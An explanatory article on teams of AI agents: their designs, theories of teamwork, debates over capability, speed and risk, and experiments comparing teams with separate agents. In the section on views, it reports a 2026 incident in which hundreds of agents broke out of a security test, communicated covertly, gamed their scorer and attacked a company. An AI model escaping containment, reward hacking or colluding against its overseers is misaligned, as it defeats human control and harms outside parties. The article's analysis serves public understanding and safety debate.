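# Teams of AI agents and their use in manufacturing and the military

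## What a team of AI agents is and how one works

A team of AI agents is two or more AI systems that work on a shared task and can affect each other's work while it is under way. Each agent pursues a goal over many steps by using tools or controlling a machine. Developers use these teams to write software and search for information, while factories and armed forces use teams of robots, vehicles and drones. Teams vary widely in size. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a research tool that starts three to five helpers at a time. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that a team of 1,000 agents had reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A large team of near-identical members with little or no fixed hierarchy is called a swarm.

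People who build teams of AI agents often compare them with human teams. Whether the comparison is accurate depends on how the agents divide the work, what information each has about the others, and how they respond when something goes wrong.

### From a language model to an agent

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when developers put it inside a loop. Suppose an online shop asks an agent to find and fix a fault that makes its program sometimes charge a customer twice for one order. A surrounding program, the harness, sends the model a prompt with the request and a list of tools. The model may reply with a tool call, such as a command to search the code for every line that charges a card. The harness runs the command and adds the output to the prompt. The model uses the longer prompt to choose the next step, perhaps opening one of the files. This repeats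 until the model returns an answer instead of a tool call. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* describes OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, in this way, and Anthropic similarly defines an agent as a language model using tools in a loop.

Every round makes the prompt longer, and a model can only take a limited amount of text into account at once. This limit, called the context window, is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Both the prompt and the model's reply count towards it. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* points out that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls for a single request, which can use up the window. In the shop's case, a few days of payment records might fill it before the agent had opened the code.

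The quality of an agent's work can drop well before its context window is full. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* gives the example of a customer-support agent that looks up an order while diagnosing a technical problem. The lookup adds more than 2,000 tokens of order history, most of it irrelevant to the diagnosis. A separate agent can read the history in its own context window and pass on only the 50 to 100 tokens that matter. Several agents can also work at the same time and divide the tools among them, which helps because an agent with more than about 20 tools often picks the wrong one. However, in Anthropic's tests, systems with several agents typically used 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. The limits of the context window are also becoming a weaker reason to split work, since harnesses can now condense old material and let one agent continue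 for much longer.

### Three designs for one task

The simplest way to give the shop's problem to a team is to put one agent in charge. This agent, the orchestrator, splits the task, assigns the parts to other agents (the workers) and combines the results. It might tell one worker to find every place where the program charges a card, another to go through the payment records, and another to list recent changes to the code. Each worker sees only its assignment and what its own tools return. It runs its own loop and sends back a short summary. The orchestrator reads the summaries, decides what caused the fault, and either writes the repair itself or assigns it.

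Vague assignments can cause errors. Anthropic's early orchestrators gave workers instructions as brief as "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker then studied the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. To address this, Anthropic had the orchestrator give each worker an objective, a format for the answer, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries.

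Errors can also enter when workers report back. Say the worker with the payment records notices that every double charge followed a slow reply from the bank. It was assigned to count the double charges, so it reports only the number. The worker reading the code has just passed over an innocent-looking line that repeats the charge when no reply arrives, and it is never told about the slow replies. According to Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), the orchestrator has to recognise that one worker's finding matters to another, and important details are often lost after several handovers.

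In a fixed chain of specialists, no agent is in charge. The developers set the order in advance, such as planner, programmer, tester and reviewer, and each agent works from what the previous one hands over. Suppose an online shop charges customers twice whenever the bank is slow. The planner reads the complaints and concludes that impatient customers are clicking the payment button twice. The programmer makes the button stop working after one click. The tester clicks twice, sees a single charge and passes the repair, and the reviewer finds the code tidy. Each agent has done its part correctly, but the repair does not stop the double charges caused by the slow bank.

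Anthropic compares such chains to the children's game in which a whispered message changes as it is passed along. In one of its experiments, agents acting as planner, implementer, tester and reviewer spent more tokens on coordination than on the work. Anthropic gives no figures for that experiment, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is. The company advises dividing work by what an agent needs to know rather than by type of activity, so the agent that writes a repair should also write its tests. It makes an exception for a checker that only runs the finished program against stated requirements, because that agent needs to know very little about the earlier work. Even so, checkers tend to run one or two tests and declare success unless their instructions tell them to run the full set.

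The remaining design has no leader and no fixed order. Several equal agents receive the same request and coordinate through shared files, logs or message boards, where they leave work and messages for each other. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) built a simple version in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*. Identical agents, each with its own context window, share a set of files and a log that they can add to but not delete from. At the start, each agent claims a numbered slot and declares an approach that differs from those already taken. As it works, it posts findings with evidence that others can reproduce. It should adopt another agent's approach only after seeing a clearly better result, and should then keep at least one variation of its own.

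In the shop, one of these peers would claim the payment records, discover that the bank was slow and post that finding. The peer reading the code could then immediately look into the repeated charge. Each agent decides for itself what to do next. A verifier keeps their work directed at the same goal. It is a test or score that shows whether a result is better than the last one. In this case, it could replay 500 old orders and count the double charges.

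A shared workspace spreads mistakes as readily as discoveries. If one peer posts that the bank is not to blame, the others may stop looking there. Peers can also get in each other's way. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, set 16 agents to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. The agents had no orchestrator and claimed tasks by writing small lock files. This worked while there were hundreds of separate failing tests to share out. When the agents turned to the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, all 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel's files with an established compiler, so that each agent had different files and bugs to work on. He also concluded that the verifier has to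 be nearly perfect, or the agents will solve the wrong problem.

Agents in a leaderless team can also keep reacting to each other's messages indefinitely without getting closer to a result, so the team needs a rule for when to stop. Anthropic suggests a time limit, a number of rounds without new findings, or an agent whose job is to decide when the answer is good enough.

Many working systems mix these designs. According to Osmani's *Claude Code Swarms*, the team feature in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has a leader that starts the team, but the members also share a task list and a mailbox for messaging each other directly. The agents may also design the team themselves. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that OpenAI still presented agent teams in 2025 with a strict architecture and formal hierarchy, whereas its 2026 agents create their own structures to suit the task.

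### A team and a set of separate attempts

Running several agents on one problem does not make them a team. The shop could start four agents in four sealed copies of its program, wait for four repairs and keep the one that passes the most tests. The chance of success would rise because there were four tries, but no agent would learn anything from another.

Park and colleagues use two terms to keep these cases apart. Best@k is the best result of k agents working separately, and team@k is the result of k agents that communicate. For tasks that an agent either solves or fails, they estimate best@k from a pool of solo runs. If s of n runs succeeded, then

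best@k = 1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain no success. If 2 of 10 solo runs fixed the shop's fault, for example, there are 210 possible groups of four, and 70 of them contain only failures. Best@4 is therefore two thirds, although a single run succeeds only one time in five.

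A team of four that fixed the fault in two thirds of its trials would therefore have gained nothing from communicating. Many claims for agent teams rest on comparisons with a single agent, which don't separate the benefit of cooperation from the benefit of extra tries. Park and colleagues gave the agents in both arrangements the same model, tools and resources per agent, and found that communication helped most when computing time was ample and progress was easy to check. Agents given equal resources may still use different amounts, so a fair comparison also has to count the tokens each side used.

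### Software agents, robots and drones

A software agent's failure can be easy to recover from, because its operators can copy, stop and restart the agent. Anthropic built its research tool so that an agent can resume from where an error occurred. If the shop's agents make the program worse, a programmer can restore yesterday's version.

Robots and drones take time to travel and, unlike software agents, cannot go back to a saved state after hitting a tree. A drone may also lose radio contact when the others need its report, and they then have to act without knowing whether it has crashed, is suffering interference or is behind a hill. IBM's *What is multi-agent collaboration?* describes drones searching a disaster site, each of which picks its own path, avoids the others and reports what it finds. It adds that agents can coordinate without messages, through the changes they make to their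 surroundings. For example, a robot that finds a shelf empty can infer that another robot has been there. The program that steers a robot or drone need not contain a language model. Factory robots, for instance, can share out jobs by auction, with each job going to the best bidder.

### What "like a human team" would require

Researchers in distributed artificial intelligence have studied groups of cooperating programs and robots since about 1980, and some tried to define exactly what makes a group a team. Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, compare ordinary traffic with a convoy. Drivers in ordinary traffic act at the same time and are coordinated by signs and rules, but only the convoy is teamwork, because its drivers have decided to do something together.

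*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) examines how acting as a team differs from coordinating individual actions. In one example, driver A is leading driver B home until B recognises the way. Each intends to do his part as long as the other does, and both know this. These intentions are not enough to make them a team. If A realises that he does not know where B lives, his goal has become impossible, and nothing in the arrangement stops him from speeding off. If B pulls over with engine trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way and drive on. Good will does not prevent such failures, because each driver can misread what the other is doing.

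Their solution is the joint persistent goal. Two agents have a goal p jointly when they mutually believe that p is not yet true and that both of them want it. (A mutual belief is one that both hold, that each believes the other holds, and so on without end.) They must also stay committed in a particular way until they mutually believe that p is achieved, that it is impossible, or that the reason for it has lapsed. Up to that point, each can count on the other to be in one of three states:

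- still wanting p;
- having privately found that p is achieved, and wanting both to know it;
- having privately found that p is impossible, and wanting both to know it.

An agent that discovers failure may therefore drop the goal, but it then takes on the goal of telling its partner. A joint intention also requires the agents to carry out an action while mutually believing throughout that they are doing it together. Levesque and colleagues derive from this several habits of human teams, such as saying "ready" at the start, confirming along the way, and repeating one's part when a partner is struggling with his.

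Levesque and colleagues assume that the agents can always reach mutual belief in the end. This limits how well the theory applies to machines in the field, since a drone with a dead radio cannot reach mutual belief with its team. They mention that agents can get round this by agreeing in advance on a condition, such as an expiry date, that dissolves the commitment. For drones, the condition might be ten minutes without contact, after which they return to base.

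Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, look more closely at the division of labour. In their example of a dinner, Kate makes the appetizer, Dan makes lasagna, and they make the dessert together. Kate does not need to know Dan's recipe, but she must not plan to use the only pan at the same time as he does. In Grosz and Kraus's theory, SharedPlans, a group has a collaborative plan when its members agree on a way to do the whole task, though perhaps not yet in every detail; when each intends that the whole task be done and that the others succeed in their parts; and when individuals or subgroups have plans for those parts. The theory distinguishes intending *to* do something, which leads an agent to plan and act, from intending *that* something be so. Kate intends to make the appetizer, and she intends that Dan be able to make the lasagna. The second intention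 gives her a reason to avoid plans that conflict with his, to help him and to keep him informed. If Dan finds that he cannot do his part, the plan becomes incomplete again and the two have to revise it.

The theories differ on whether a team needs a special kind of joint commitment. Levesque and colleagues define one, while Grosz and Kraus get by with the beliefs and intentions of individuals. For judging a team of AI agents the disagreement matters little, because both accounts lead to much the same demands on behaviour. In the shop they would look like this:

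- The agents have a common goal. Each works towards an end to the double charges, and not just towards completing its own assignment.
- They know who does what, so that two of them do not rewrite the same file.
- They adjust to each other. When one finds the slow bank, the others change their plans.
- They help a member in trouble, for example by taking over a search that has overwhelmed another agent's context window.
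- They warn the others when a plan fails, even if nobody asks.

An observer can look for all of this in a team's logs without settling whether a language model really has beliefs or intentions. The designs give agents different opportunities to cooperate. A worker that can report only to its orchestrator has no direct way to help or warn another worker, however capable it is. The peer agents in Park and colleagues' design can do both, and are instructed to publish findings and counterevidence. Carlini's agents could see from lock files who was doing what, but they had no dedicated channel for messages.

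Before language models, agents mostly exchanged messages whose form and meaning programmers had fixed. An agent with a language model can read a customer's complaint or another agent's unfinished plan, and it can explain in ordinary words why a repair failed. This makes communication far easier, but saying "I will take the payment code" does not commit an agent to doing it. Grosz and Kraus held that developers must design agents to collaborate from the start and cannot add the ability later. Many of today's teams try to add it later through written instructions to models that learned to work alone, although OpenAI now also trains some of its models alongside other agents.

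## The main views on what agent teams change

Two events in 2026 brought agent teams to wide attention. In July, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke out of a security test together and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Commentators disagree about what such events mean. Some believe that cooperation will make AI more capable, as it did with people. Others think that a team mainly reaches the same result sooner by using more computation. Some fear dangers that nobody can find by testing agents one at a time, while others think that words like "swarm" make an ordinary engineering failure sound like a conspiracy.

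### Cooperation as a source of capability

In a June 2025 podcast interview, Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher and a pioneer in teaching AI to win at poker and other multiplayer games, called the AIs of the day "kind of like the cavemen of AI". According to Understanding AI, he meant that they were isolated and lacked cooperation and civilisation. The idea is listed as the "AI Civilization" hypothesis in the chapters of the interview, Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*.

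The comparison works because people who lived in caves had brains much like ours but lacked what later generations learned and passed on. Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, likewise credits human success more to accumulated culture than to individual brains. If the same holds for AI, a model that can build on the work of others could achieve far more without becoming more intelligent.

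Brown also thought earlier agent teams had disappointed partly because researchers relied on strategies that needed too much guidance and would not scale. Another reason was that developers had trained the models to reason alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. Brown said training them to cooperate was very difficult. When OpenAI's agents began to talk to each other during training, he said, it was his biggest "feel the AGI" moment since the arrival of reasoning models. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.) If Brown is right about the training, experiments with models that learned to work alone are weak evidence of what teams will eventually be able to do.

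Ethan Mollick, who teaches managers, had expected that people would have to design organisations for agents much as they design companies, and that working out how would take time. In One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm*, he concludes instead that organising work "is just one more thing AI can learn to do". He connects this to the "bitter lesson" of AI research, that better learning systems and more computation tend to beat elaborate rules written by people.

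Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), three members of a Google research group, give a more detailed version of the argument in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They reject the popular picture of a single machine that improves itself until it far surpasses humanity. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of living and working together. Primate intelligence grew with the size of the social group. Language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy then stored it in institutions that outlasted their members. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounts did for the wider economy, and they describe the system he served as "functionally more intelligent than he was".

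Evans and colleagues find the same pattern inside individual models. In earlier work, they reported that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 improve by staging something like a debate between perspectives that question and correct each other, not just by thinking for longer. Strengthening this conversational style improved accuracy, and models rewarded only for correct answers developed more of it on their own. They conclude that good reasoning is social even when it happens in one mind. But they think a single conversation is a poor substitute for a real organisation, which has specialists, a hierarchy and planned disagreement. They imagine an agent that meets a hard problem and starts a group of copies to discuss it. A copy that gets stuck could start its own group, and each group would dissolve once its problem was solved. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa shares their expectation,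 and writes in *AI Colonies Are Coming* (2026) that the frontier of AI is what a colony of models can accomplish together.

The evidence from inside the models can also support the opposite conclusion, because if one model can hold a useful debate with itself, some of the benefit of a team is available without a team. The comparison with human history also has a weakness, since copies of one model start with the same knowledge and blind spots, while people in a group have led different lives and know different things. The copies can learn from each other only once they have read different material or tried different approaches, which is why Park and colleagues told their agents to choose approaches that nobody else had taken.

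### Speed bought with computation

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, also starts from human teams, but he takes a more modest lesson from them. Economists have long known that adding people to a task can get it done sooner, usually at the cost of more hours of work in total. They describe the effect with a number between 0 and 1, written λ (lambda). If one agent needs time T for a task, a team of N agents needs

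T / N^λ,

and the total labour is that time multiplied by N, or T × N^(1−λ).

Economists use a "stepping on toes" parameter, λ, to describe how much adding workers speeds up a job. Carlini's 16 agents, which overwrote each other's fixes, are an example of the problem it is named for. With λ = 1, a hundred agents finish a hundred times as fast as one agent and use the same total labour. With λ = 0.5, they finish only ten times as fast and use ten times as much labour. With λ = 0, the other 99 agents don't speed up the work at all. Understanding AI reports that Ord puts λ between 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, close to economists' estimates for people. AI agents might therefore cooperate as well as human teams do and still show sharply diminishing returns.

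Ord's calculation applies to tasks that one agent would eventually finish. It can't be used to determine whether a team could solve a problem that a single agent never would. The futurist Ramez Naam addresses that question in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* He distinguishes speed from intelligence, which he defines as the ability to solve harder problems, and he thinks extra agents add much more speed than intelligence.

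Naam ranks five possible returns from adding agents, from best to worst. In the first, doubling the number of agents more than doubles output. In the second, it exactly doubles output. In the third, output grows as a power of the number of agents, with an exponent below 1. Doubling output then takes 4 times as many agents if the exponent is 0.5, 32 times as many if it is 0.2, and 1,024 times as many if it is 0.1. In the fourth, each tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount of output, and in the fifth, each tenfold increase adds less than the one before. Naam reads the clearest evidence from larger teams as placing their gains in intelligence in the last two categories. Ord's figures rank higher, but they are compatible with Naam's estimate because they measure speed rather than intelligence.

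Naam criticises forecasts in which huge numbers of AI researchers improve AI faster and faster. In one model, Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth assume that twice as many researchers write twice as many papers. In another, Alan Chan and colleagues assume that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast at a given level of technology, which would belong on the top rung. Naam objects that forecasters need to measure how much the extra agents contribute as well as how many there are. He also points out that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, assumed that every member of his imagined "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would be a genius, so a million copies of a weaker model would not be equivalent. Naam suspects that parallel agents are good at searching through many variations of an idea but much worse at having a new one. He admits that there is little data and that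 the returns may change.

Brown himself has lent support to this side. Asked about Navier–Stokes in September 2026, he said, "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent." He attributed the success to the very powerful model OpenAI had trained. He had no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 agents and thought 1,000 might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI had not run that comparison because it would have been so expensive. The 10% figure is therefore an informed guess that has not been tested by experiment. It is compatible with his remark about cavemen, which concerned what cooperation may achieve after long development rather than a single result in 2026.

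In some fields, people can also turn speed into capability. Understanding AI gives the example of AI research, where the findings of agents that run many experiments at once can make the next model more intelligent, even though the agents themselves do not become more intelligent. Waiting for the experiments to finish uses up some of the time saved. Brown does not expect AI research to become a hundred times faster soon, but he does not rule out a threefold gain.

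### Dangers that appear only in groups

Most AI safety work tries to make individual models act in accordance with human values, which researchers call alignment. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, argue that alignment is necessary but will not be enough. They give the example of a hundred fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, out of conscience or fear of a fine. The other ten carry on and return with a full catch, and next time fewer boats will turn back. The captains have laws and reputations to restrain them, but nobody has yet built anything comparable for AI agents, which will meet competitors built by other companies, some with different values and some with none.

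Bariach and Law use the term "unruly swarms" for populations of agents "whose interactions produce behaviors that cannot be predicted by aligning agents individually". They expect such swarms because bad actors will always be present and because agents that are individually aligned are not necessarily aligned as a group.

The boats illustrate only the first reason, since they compete with each other and have no common task, and so are not a team. The chain of specialists in the online shop mildly illustrates the second, because every agent did its part correctly and the shop still got the wrong repair. In both cases, testing each agent separately would have revealed few problems. Bariach and Law therefore want as much effort to go into the conditions and incentives under which agents meet as into the agents themselves.

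David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, founded Evitable, a non-profit that campaigns for a moratorium on AI development. In CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm," and why is it giving tech experts nightmares?*, he compares the July agents, whose usual guardrails OpenAI had switched off for its test, to prison inmates whose guards have taken off their handcuffs. The inmates can now help each other and contact allies outside. He also compares a swarm to a beehive, whose members all work for the hive and "may even be better viewed as having one single mind".

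These comparisons suggest different remedies. Prisoners each have their own reasons to escape, and cooperation only makes escape easier, so stronger restraints on each prisoner would help. In a hive, the behaviour that matters belongs to the whole, and studying a single bee would reveal little about it. If swarms are like hives, even thorough tests of single agents will miss the danger.

Tom Davenport, who co-wrote a book on AI agents, goes furthest. He has no objection to agents in general, but *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (Davenport, 2026) concludes that "large swarms of agents should be outlawed". He argues that agents need a person to check their work if they are to behave well and accurately, and that a person can follow only a small group, "perhaps fewer than ten". Above that number, he argues, neither one person nor a group of people can keep track of everything the agents do, and the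 potential for harm seems to grow as well. He finds support in a Google DeepMind paper that draws on Elinor Ostrom, the political economist who studied how communities manage shared resources. The paper calls ease of monitoring the most important condition for governing such resources in common. It expresses hope that agents will monitor each other, but concedes that nobody has solved how to do this. Davenport would rather rely on people to monitor agents, in groups small enough for people to manage.

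Davenport offers no measurement to support the limit of ten, which would permit Anthropic's research tool, with its three to five helpers, but forbid Carlini's team of 16 programming agents. A limit on team size might also have missed the case that worries Davenport most, the July test, because OpenAI intended those agents to work separately and nobody had launched a swarm. A ban that covered such a case would have to limit the number of agents that could reach each other, including through channels their operators don't know about, so it would regulate isolation as well as team size.

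Others accept the danger and favour different remedies. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains cybersecurity specialists, told CBS News that television and the internet also brought significant dangers. He expects people to stay in control if they establish who has access to the technology, find out what those users do with it, and set legal limits. Evans and colleagues doubt that the usual way of training models, in which people rate the answers, can work for billions of agents. They compare it to a parent correcting a child. They propose giving agents roles that come with rules and are checked by others, which they call institutional alignment. Courts already work this way, so they do not depend on the virtue of a particular judge. Under the proposal, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring program.

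In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) considers what happens when the agents belong to different owners. He writes that it still matters whether a single model behaves well, but that this question is too narrow for such a world. He thinks a few large platforms will probably each govern their own agents tightly, while nobody has the authority to settle disputes between platforms. A person harmed by what many agents did together might then find no one able to put it right.

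### The dispute over the word "swarm"

Cal Newport, a computer scientist, thinks much of this alarm comes from the vocabulary. In *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?*, he points out that an agent hands steps to other agents to keep its own prompt uncluttered. He says the resulting "agent swarm" is "probably better described as a prompt management strategy".

This accurately describes an orchestrator and its workers, but it describes the July agents poorly. Several readers pointed out to Newport that these agents had run in parallel on separate tasks and had found a way to communicate. In a correction added on 1 September 2026, he accepted that OpenAI had run many hundreds of independent loops with little or no orchestration. He also wrote that the model's reported training for cooperation might have made the messages between them "somewhat expected".

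His other arguments do not depend on that point. The most alarming quotations from July came from the agents' written reasoning, and studies have shown that such reasoning may have little to do with how a model reached its answer. Models are also trained on much science fiction about rebellious machines, and tend to imitate it when a prompt identifies them as AI systems. Newport therefore thinks it irresponsible to select dramatic passages and present them as evidence of malice. One reader replied that it can still be useful to speak of agents as having beliefs and goals. For example, the agents would probably not have done many of the things they did without "believing" that the scorer would check how they got their answers. An observer can test such a prediction without deciding what goes on inside the model.

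Critics of the vocabulary say the agents were trying to get a good score, which required no hostile intentions. OpenAI described much of the July behaviour as reward hacking, which means raising a test score in a way the designers did not intend. Social Europe's *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI* compares this to schools that teach to the test and companies that sacrifice long-term aims to quarterly targets. Once a measure brings rewards, those who pursue it may stop serving the purpose behind it, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

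Farrell and Shalizi, in *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*, offer a different explanation that also doesn't assume machines have a will. They compare language models to the singers of epic poems, who recombined familiar heroes, fights and turns of plot at each performance rather than memorising thousands of lines. A model has also absorbed practical knowledge, so as an agent it can act out a story in the world as well as tell it. On this account, agents that write about sacrifice for the collective are drawing on a plot that people wrote, though the resulting attack is on a real company.

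If the behaviour is ordinary, ordinary engineering and law should be able to deal with it. Newport wants AI companies to stop letting such systems run unsupervised for long periods. He also wants regulators to restrict the systems and make companies liable for the damage. For security work, he would have a person talk with the model and decide on each step. *When "Agentic" Goes Rogue* (2026), written before the July attack, blames developers who treat autonomy as the main virtue and expect coordination to emerge by itself. Long before language models, researchers had established that useful teams need explicit roles, norms, protocols and incentives.

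One of Newport's readers objected to these remedies because a person cannot approve every step of a long task, and because long-running agents can do work for which no safer substitute exists. Warwick Powell doubts that better engineering can be enough. In *The Linguistic Foundations of "Agents on the Loose"*, he argues that because language is open-ended, agents that work through it will keep finding unexpected paths, and nobody can control them by decree. He rejects both the idea that agents have formed their own intentions and the idea that their developers simply failed to control them well.

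Morris, who studies how groups form norms and trust, also accepts that words matter but reaches the opposite conclusion from Newport. He thinks "swarm" is too weak a word for the July agents. Birds in a flock react to their nearest neighbours and follow no shared plan, whereas human tribes have common rules, make sacrifices for the group and build institutions that preserve their ways. Morris sees all these tribal features in the July logs, where agents agreed on commands and created identity badges to expose impostors, so he calls the agents a tribe. Part of his evidence is the written reasoning that Newport distrusts, but an observer can confirm the badges and commands without trusting that reasoning. His claim that the behaviour arose spontaneously is harder to defend, since OpenAI trained some of its models to work with other agents.

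Understanding AI acknowledges that "swarm" is an uncomfortable word but defends using it because the agents were mostly clones working together. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since Morris uses "swarm" for groups that coordinate only through local reactions. The broader sense of the word also covers what he calls a tribe, and implies nothing about minds or motives.

### Where the views fit together and where they conflict

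A person can accept that the July agents were only chasing a score and still find groups of agents dangerous. War on the Rocks' *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI* warns against attributing loyalty or a fear of death to the agents, but calls the technical explanation "more troubling" because it means deception needs no malice. Any system that expects a grade and finds a shortcut has a reason to hide it. Social Europe similarly calls the word "civilisation" excessive, but argues that regulators are wrong to examine only single models. It compares them to regulators who examined individual banks before the financial crisis and missed the risks in the system as a whole.

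Someone can believe that agent teams have a new collective capability without believing that they have a collective mind. Baronchelli writes of the July agents in *AI: the swarm is here*, "This was not an awakening. It was coordination." The agents had no commander who knew everything. Their message board kept each agent's discoveries available to the others, which was enough for the group to remember and learn.

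A team of agents can be dangerous even if it only adds speed. Ayham Boucher, who heads AI innovation work at Cornell, told CBS News that people take a long time to assemble a group of cybersecurity experts and agree on a plan, while agents could decide on one very quickly. Defenders might have too little time to respond, even if the attack used only known methods.

Other disagreements are real. Brown and Naam disagree about what very large teams will achieve on the hardest problems, with Brown hoping for an AI civilisation and Naam doubtful. Evans and colleagues look forward to societies of billions of agents that check each other, but Davenport would make such societies illegal. Newport believes that loosely supervised agents are not the future of AI, while OpenAI is training its models to work in groups of such agents. The four views lead to different answers to the questions below.

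| Question | Cooperation adds capability | Teams mainly buy speed | Groups bring new dangers | It is ordinary optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can one agent match a team if it has enough time and computation? | Not on every problem | Usually | Either answer is possible | Either answer is possible |
| What happens as a team grows? | Well-organised teams keep reaching harder problems | The work gets faster, with shrinking returns | People lose track, and the group becomes harder to predict | Errors multiply unless developers set roles and limits |
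| Do safe single agents make a safe team? | Only with good institutions around them | No prediction | Not necessarily | Only if the score rewards what people actually want |
| What should people do? | Train agents to cooperate and build institutions for them | Improve the model first, and add agents when time matters | Test whole groups, change their incentives or limit their size | Repair tests and access controls, supervise agents and hold companies liable |
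| What would count against the view? | Single agents with equal resources keep catching up | Teams solve problems that single agents never solve | Tests of single agents reliably predict what groups do | Agents with sound goals and tight controls still organise against their instructions |

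## Whether teams solve what single agents cannot

If the main advantage of teams is speed, a single agent with enough time and computation should eventually catch up with them. Park and colleagues tested this by comparing teams with the same number of agents working separately, each with equal resources. On two tasks, they also gave one agent the whole team's resources.

### Games without instructions

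Park and colleagues ran their first test on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small grid-based games. Players have to work out the rules, the goal and the effect of each control by playing. Each game has 6 to 10 levels, and the later ones depend on what a player learned in the earlier ones. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from Anthropic, on the 25 public games. They chose a model that struggles with the games because newer ones, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solve them easily and would leave a team little to add. Each agent could take only a limited number of actions per level, but thinking and reading did not count as actions.

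Single agents tried each game 64 times, and teams of three and teams of five tried it 20 times each. Averaged over all games, teams of three solved 4.6%, compared with 1.4% for the best of three separate agents, and teams of five solved 8.0%, compared with 2.2% for the best of five. It took 13 separate agents to match the team of three and 33 to match the team of five, so the advantage of communicating grew with the size of the team.

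The whole result comes from four games, because no team of five ever finished any of the other 21. The table shows how often each arrangement solved those four. The figures for 33 agents on individual games come from applying the best@k formula to the solo trials.

| Game | Best of 5 separate agents | Best of 33 separate agents | Team of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT09 | 39.9% | 99% | 100% |
| LP85 | 0% | 0% | 65% |
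| AR25 | 7.8% | 52% | 20% |
| SB26 | 7.8% | 52% | 15% |
| Average over all 25 games | 2.2% | 8.1% | 8.0% |

The team of five and the 33 separate agents have nearly the same average, but they did well on different games. Only one of 64 solo runs solved AR25, and only one solved SB26, so 33 runs have about an even chance of including the successful one on each game. No solo run solved LP85. Those 64 failures do not prove that a single agent could never solve it, since they are compatible (at 95% confidence) with a success rate as high as 4.6%. But even at that rate, at least one of five separate agents would succeed only about 21% of the time, far less often than the team did.

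A longer run did not help a lone agent much either. Park and colleagues gave one agent five times the usual number of actions on LP85 and SB26, to match a whole team's total. It never finished SB26, and its success rate on LP85 peaked at 10%, while the team still cleared the fifth level in 90% of its trials. They chose these two games because teams had done well on them, so the result shows that extra actions sometimes cannot replace a team, but it does not show how often this is true.

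Teams of five used more computation than five separate agents. They wrote about 24 million tokens in total, nearly twice as many, because the limit applied to actions and not to text. The extra text does not explain their success, though, because matching a team took 33 separate agents, which used 4.9 times as many tokens. Communication also improved the ordinary members, not just the best one. On a score that compares how efficiently agents and people play, the average member of a team of five reached 8.9%, about the same as the best of five separate agents, while a typical agent on its own reached 3.8%.

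With small budgets, separate agents did better than teams. They stayed ahead until each had written about 400,000 tokens, because the teams first had to spend time coordinating. When five teammates had to share the number of actions allowed to one agent, they did worse than a single agent on both games and never got past the first level of LP85.

Whether a single agent can solve a task depends on which model it runs. A single Sonnet 4.6 agent failed to solve LP85 in every trial, but a stronger model can solve it. On these games, a team of weaker agents did some of what a better model can do alone. A team that beats the best result anyone has reached is more impressive, and Park and colleagues report two such cases.

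### Building on each other's ideas

In the first, the agents wrote a program to pack polyominoes, which are shapes made of connected squares, like Tetris pieces. The program had to fit each set of pieces into as small a rectangle as possible within two seconds. A separate scorer ran it on 70 hidden sets and gave the agents a score for how full the rectangles were, with 1 being perfect.

Given three hours, the best of 20 teams of three Sonnet 4.6 agents scored 0.945. The best of 60 agents working separately, with the same total agent-hours, scored 0.883. A team had also set the previous record of 0.894, using four agents that ran the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 and shared a memory.

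In the winning team's logs, the first agent tried placing pieces in rows and then along the upper edge of the pile, and saw that both methods left enclosed gaps. It then proposed putting each piece where it would touch the most occupied squares, but its own version was slow, and the score hardly moved for half an hour. The second agent rebuilt the method from the first agent's message without reading its code, made it faster, and had it try every orientation of each piece, which raised the score above 0.90. The third agent also counted contact with the walls of the box, and further refinements brought the score to 0.945. The best agent working alone had also tried the rule about touching occupied squares but could not get it to work as well in three hours. Other teams considered searching all orientations but ran into the time limit, so sharing ideas did not guarantee this improvement.

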